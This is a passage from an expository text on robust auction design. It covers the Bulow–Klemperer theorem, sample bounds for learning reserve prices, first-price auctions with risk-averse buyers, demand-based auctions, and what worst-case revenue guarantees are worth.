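The uniform prior is a favourable case, because no value can be more than twice the average. If instead a buyer accepts a price p with probability 1/(1 + p), one buyer in a hundred would pay 99 or more. The second-highest of n values then averages n − 1, while a high enough reserve earns almost n. With two buyers, a reserve of 99 sells 2% of the time but earns 1.98 on average.

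| Buyers | Share of the optimum without a reserve, uniform prior | The same, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 90% |

The last column is a lower bound on the share for every regular prior. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a proof that when n ≥ 2 risk-neutral buyers have the same regular prior, the second-price auction without a reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue. The proof uses a theorem about adding a buyer.

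### One more buyer instead of a reserve

*Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) proves that a seller earns at least as much from n + 1 buyers without a reserve as from n buyers with the best possible auction. With values uniform on [0, 1], the best auction earns 1/4 from one buyer, compared with 1/3 from two buyers without a reserve. The best auction earns 5/12 from two buyers, compared with 1/2 from three without a reserve.

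The proof compares virtual values. With n buyers and the best reserve, the seller earns the average of the largest of ψ₁, …, ψₙ and zero. With another buyer and no reserve, she earns the average of the largest of ψ₁, …, ψₙ₊₁, so the new buyer's virtual value replaces the zero. The average of that virtual value equals the revenue from charging one buyer a price that every type accepts. If the lowest type is 0, this revenue is zero. Replacing a fixed zero with an independent random number that averages zero cannot lower the average of the maximum.

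Adding a second buyer does not always raise revenue. When the first buyer's value is above 1/2, a fixed price of 1/2 earns 1/2, while an auction with a second buyer earns 11/24 on average. The auction makes up for this when the first buyer's value is below 1/2, because the fixed price then earns nothing.

To derive the share 1 − 1/n from this theorem, suppose a seller with n − 1 buyers invents one more. She draws the invented buyer's value from the prior, runs the optimal auction for n buyers, and keeps the object if the invented buyer wins. She loses only that buyer's payments, which are 1/n of the total on average, so the optimum for n − 1 buyers is at least 1 − 1/n of the optimum for n. By the theorem, a second-price auction with n buyers earns at least the optimum for n − 1, and therefore at least 1 − 1/n of the optimum for n.

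The theorem requires a regular prior that all the buyers share. Suppose each buyer's value is 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, a distribution that is not regular. A price of 10 earns 1 from a single buyer, while a second-price auction with two buyers earns only 0.1. The extra buyer must also be "serious", meaning he values the object at least as much as the seller does. If the second buyer in the uniform example is serious only with probability p, the auction earns p/3, so it beats the fixed price only when p is above 3/4.

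The comparison covers every possible auction only if types are independent. With correlated types, the seller could use side bets to extract the full surplus from n buyers, and an extra buyer might not be worth as much. Bulow and Klemperer show that, in a rising-bid auction, adding a buyer still raises expected revenue more than setting the best reserve does if a high value for one buyer makes high values for the others more likely.

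They apply the theorem to company takeovers. In 1993 the board of Paramount agreed to terms with Viacom that discouraged a rival bidder, QVC, and argued that these terms had secured a better price. The theorem implies that Paramount would gain more from a second serious bidder than from negotiating with one, however skilfully.

If the seller has m identical units and each buyer wants one, she may need m extra buyers to match the optimal revenue. Babaioff, Feng and Luo (2026), in *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions*, show that fewer are enough if the hazard rate f/(1 − F) never falls, which rules out fat tails. In that case, if the market is large and starts with as many units as buyers, she needs about 44% more buyers rather than 100% more.

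### Learning the prior from past values

A seller may have records of what similar buyers were willing to pay, such as honest bids in earlier second-price auctions. If she faces one buyer with a regular prior and has just one such value, charging it earns her, on average, at least half of what the best price would earn.

Hartline gives a geometric proof that, for a regular prior, a price drawn at random from the prior earns at least half the expected revenue of the best price. The probability x that the drawn price sells is uniform between 0 and 1, so the seller's expected revenue is the area under the curve that plots revenue against x. This curve is concave when the prior is regular, so the triangle that joins its two ends to its peak fits under it. The height of the peak is the best price's expected revenue, and the triangle's area is half that height. With uniform values, the drawn price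 earns two-thirds of what the best price earns.

A second sample raises the guarantee only to 50.9%, according to Jin, Lu and Xiao (2019), in *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions*. Getting close to the optimum takes many more. Let ε be the share of revenue that the seller is willing to lose. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples she needs are:

| What she has to learn | Any regular prior | Hazard rate never falls |
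|---|---|---|
| A price for one buyer | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^1.5 |
| One reserve for all n buyers | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Myerson's auction for n different buyers | n/ε³ | n/ε² |

The first row comes from *Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014), the second from Jin and colleagues, and the third from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019). In the last two rows, each sample lists one past value for each buyer. The bounds of 1/ε² and n/ε² also cover priors with finitely many values, which partly explains why they exceed the figure for one buyer.

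A seller who knows only that the prior is regular needs eight times as many samples to halve her loss. The earliest general bound was far larger. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2015) proved that about n¹⁰/ε⁷ samples are enough for n buyers with different regular priors.

The number of buyers matters in the last row because the seller has to rank every buyer's virtual values against the others'. With one common reserve, the outcome depends only on the two highest bids, so she needs to learn only their distribution. An auction with the best common reserve is optimal for identical buyers with a regular prior, but it may not be for different buyers, such as Alice and Bob in the earlier example.

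A seller who treats the sampled values as the prior and computes the optimal auction can do very badly when the prior has a fat tail. If one of a hundred samples is enormous, she will estimate that an enormous price would sell 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore have her lower her estimate of the chance that a value exceeds any given level, by roughly the likely sampling error, before she computes the auction. She doesn't need to know whether the prior is regular or has an increasing hazard rate for this correction to work.

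### Risk aversion with a cap

To choose the optimal auction, a seller needs to know how buyers feel about risk as well as the prior. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (Fu, Hartline and Hoy, 2018) studies a simple form of risk aversion in which a buyer's utility equals their gain up to a cap C, and equals C for any larger gain. A small C means strong risk aversion, and an infinite C means none. All buyers have the same C, and losers neither pay nor receive anything.

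The second-price auction can do very badly with such buyers. Let C be 1, and suppose each of two buyers accepts a price p with probability 1/p, for p between 1 and 1,000. The second-price auction earns about 2, and no reserve improves on this. In the first-price auction, no buyer bids more than 1 below his value, because a buyer who already stands to gain 1 gains nothing more from a lower price, and a lower bid would win less often. The higher of the two values averages 13.8, so the first-price auction earns at least 12.8. Its advantage grows without bound as the upper limit of 1,000 rises.

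Fu and colleagues prove that the first-price auction earns at least a fifth of the optimal revenue when two or more buyers share a regular prior. The seller can run it without knowing the prior or C, but the buyers need to know both to work out their bids.

The proof first simplifies the optimal auction so that every winner pays either his full value v or v − C. A buyer gets no extra utility from gaining more than C, so the seller can raise his price until he gains exactly C. If he gains something between 0 and C, she can replace his price with a lottery between v and v − C that keeps his average gain the same. His utility is linear in this range, so he is as well off as before, and lying becomes no more attractive to other types.

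Next comes an upper bound on what such an auction can earn. Revenue is at most the sum of three averages:

- the winner's virtual value, counted when it is positive
- the same amount again, counted only when the winner pays v − C
- v − C itself, counted when it is positive and the winner pays v − C.

Each of the first two is at most the optimal revenue from risk-neutral buyers. The third is at most the revenue from a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays the larger of the second-highest bid and v − C.

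The first-price auction earns at least as much as either this modified auction or the ordinary second-price auction. With two buyers, the ordinary second-price auction earns at least half of the risk-neutral optimum, so the first two averages together are at most four times first-price revenue. Adding the third average raises the bound to five times. With n buyers, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 + 2n/(n − 1) times first-price revenue, which is 4 times for three buyers and approaches 3 times as n grows.

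The first-price auction does much better than this for less extreme priors. Suppose two buyers have values uniform between 0 and 1, and C is 0.2. Buyers with values up to 0.4 bid half their value, and the others bid their value less 0.2, so the auction earns 0.477 on average. A winner never pays more than his value, and the higher value averages 0.667, so the optimal auction earns at most 0.667. The first-price auction therefore earns at least 71% of the optimum.

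The ban on payments to or from losers makes it easier to get close to the optimum, because it rules out the insurance and penalties in Maskin and Riley's auction. Fu and colleagues call the ban "ill motivated" for risk-averse buyers, and leave open whether the first-price auction stays within a constant factor of the optimum without the ban.

### Asking buyers for demand curves

In *Selling to Non-linear Agents*, Feng, Hartline and Li (2026) allow almost any utility function and let losers pay. They assume only that a buyer never demands more when the price rises. The seller must know each buyer's *expected demand curve*. Suppose she sells chances of winning at a fixed price per unit of probability, and the buyer pays whether or not he wins. The curve shows how large a chance of winning he would buy at each price, averaged over his possible types. She can estimate it from past purchases at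 posted prices, without learning why buyers demand what they do.

Their *demand-based auction* turns each buyer's report into a random bid:

1. Each buyer reports his own demand curve.
2. The seller draws a bid for him. The bid is at least p with the same probability that he demands at price p.
3. She runs Myerson's auction on these bids, as if they were the values of risk-neutral buyers with the same expected demand curves. The other buyers' bids determine the price he faces.
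4. He wins if his random bid reaches that price. Whether or not he wins, he pays the price times the chance of winning he demanded at it.

For example, suppose a buyer values the object at 100 but has only 30 to spend. At a price of 60 he demands a 50% chance of winning, so his random bid is at least 60 half the time. If the others' bids set his price at 60, he pays 30 for that chance. In an ordinary second-price auction he would bid 30 and lose.

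Each buyer faces a price he can't affect and gets the chance of winning he would choose at that price, so the auction is strategy-proof. Baisa's probability demand mechanism isn't strategy-proof, because it charges less for the first units of probability than for the last. A buyer's random bids, averaged over his types, follow his expected demand curve, so the seller earns what Myerson's auction would earn from risk-neutral buyers with those curves.

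If the object is equivalent to an amount of money θ, a risk-averse buyer facing a constant price never wants to buy just a chance of getting it. Below θ, buying the object outright gives him a larger average gain and no risk, and above θ he buys nothing. He therefore behaves like a risk-neutral buyer, and the seller doesn't need to know anyone's attitude to risk. With identical buyers and a regular prior, the demand-based auction is a second-price auction with the usual reserve.

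Feng and colleagues prove that a seller who knows only the expected demand curves can't guarantee more revenue than the demand-based auction earns. The buyers might be risk-neutral, in which case no auction earns more than Myerson's. The demand-based auction earns that same amount whatever the buyers' true preferences are.

A seller who also knew the utility functions and the distribution of types could earn more. For one object, the demand-based auction guarantees these shares of what she could earn:

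| Buyers | Condition on values | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, to any degree | hazard rate never falls | 22% |
| Limited by a budget the seller knows | regular | 60% |
| Limited by a private budget, independent of value | regular | 20% |
| Limited by a budget correlated with value | regular | none |

Every guarantee includes the 60% factor, which comes from comparing the auction with a seller who can sell more than one object at some profiles, as long as the average is at most one. The rest of the loss comes from selling to one buyer at a constant price per unit of probability instead of offering the best menu of lotteries. For a risk-averse buyer, no menu can earn more than the average value of the object to those who get it. If the hazard rate never falls, some fixed price earns at least 1/e of that average, or about 37%, so the combined guarantee is 37% of 60%, or about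 22%.

The hazard rate condition explains why this guarantee does not contradict the capped-utility example. In that example, the second-price auction failed because the prior had a fat tail, which made the average value far higher than the revenue from any fixed price.

When budgets depend on values, the seller can exploit the link. If buyers with higher values have smaller budgets, she can design each option for one type and include a tiny chance that the buyer must pay that type's whole budget. Higher types can't afford the options meant for lower types, so she can charge each type almost its full value. Maskin and Riley's random price deterred a very risk-averse high type in much the same way. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could use such a scheme in practice.

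### How much a guarantee is worth

If a guarantee holds for every prior in a large class, a seller can choose an auction without relying on an estimate she can't check. Hartline compares a simple auction's proportional loss to the commission charged by a marketplace such as eBay. A seller may accept either for convenience. Studying guarantees also shows which auctions can perform arbitrarily badly, such as the second-price auction when buyers have tight private budgets.

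But a seller who is guaranteed a fifth of the optimum can't tell from the guarantee how much of the other four-fifths she is likely to lose. In the earlier example, with two buyers whose values are uniformly distributed and who have constant absolute risk aversion of 4, the optimum was 0.466. By our calculation, a first-price auction without a reserve earns 0.410, or 88% of the optimum. Feng and colleagues also find small losses in simulations with 200 buyers and 20 units, where offering prices to one buyer after another earns at least 87% of the optimum from risk-averse buyers. They argue that the exact constants matter less than the comparison between kinds of buyers, which shows that learning about correlated budgets can be worth far more than learning about risk attitudes.

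The answer also depends on what the seller wants to guarantee. Suppose she knows only that a single buyer's value is between 1 and 100. To guarantee the largest amount of revenue, she charges 1. To guarantee the largest share of the best price's revenue, she draws a random price that earns 17.8% of the buyer's value, whatever it is. To keep her largest possible loss in money as small as possible, she draws a price between 36.8 and 100. Hartline gives formulas for all three rules, from which we can work out what they earn under two possible priors:

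| Rule | Value uniform from 1 to 100 | Value uniform from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest guaranteed revenue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest guaranteed share | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Smallest possible loss | 20.2 | 0 |
| Best price if she knew the prior | 25.3 | 2.8 |

The guaranteed share avoids the worst result in both columns, but it is never close to the best price. Hartline prefers it because it means the same thing whether the object is worth cents or millions. Critics object that a share depends on which outcome we count as zero. An auction that earns 50 when the optimum is 100 gets half the optimum, but if the seller could have sold the object elsewhere for 40, it gets only a sixth of the possible gain over that sale.

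Designing for the worst prior can also reduce revenue under an ordinary one. With two buyers and a regular prior, the second-price auction guarantees half of the optimal revenue. The seller can raise this guarantee to 52.4% by sometimes charging the higher bidder a fixed multiple of the lower bid. Under the fat-tailed prior at the start of this section, always charging double the lower bid raises revenue from 1 to 1.23. Under the uniform prior, it cuts revenue from 1/3 to 1/6 because the higher bidder often refuses to pay that price.

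Even the best possible design would raise the guarantee only slightly, since no auction can guarantee more than 55.6%. The best auction found so far, which may sell to the lower bidder, guarantees 52.5%. If the seller can establish that the hazard rate never falls, the plain second-price auction guarantees 71.5%. She therefore gains more from knowing a little about how likely very high values are than from any redesign of the auction.
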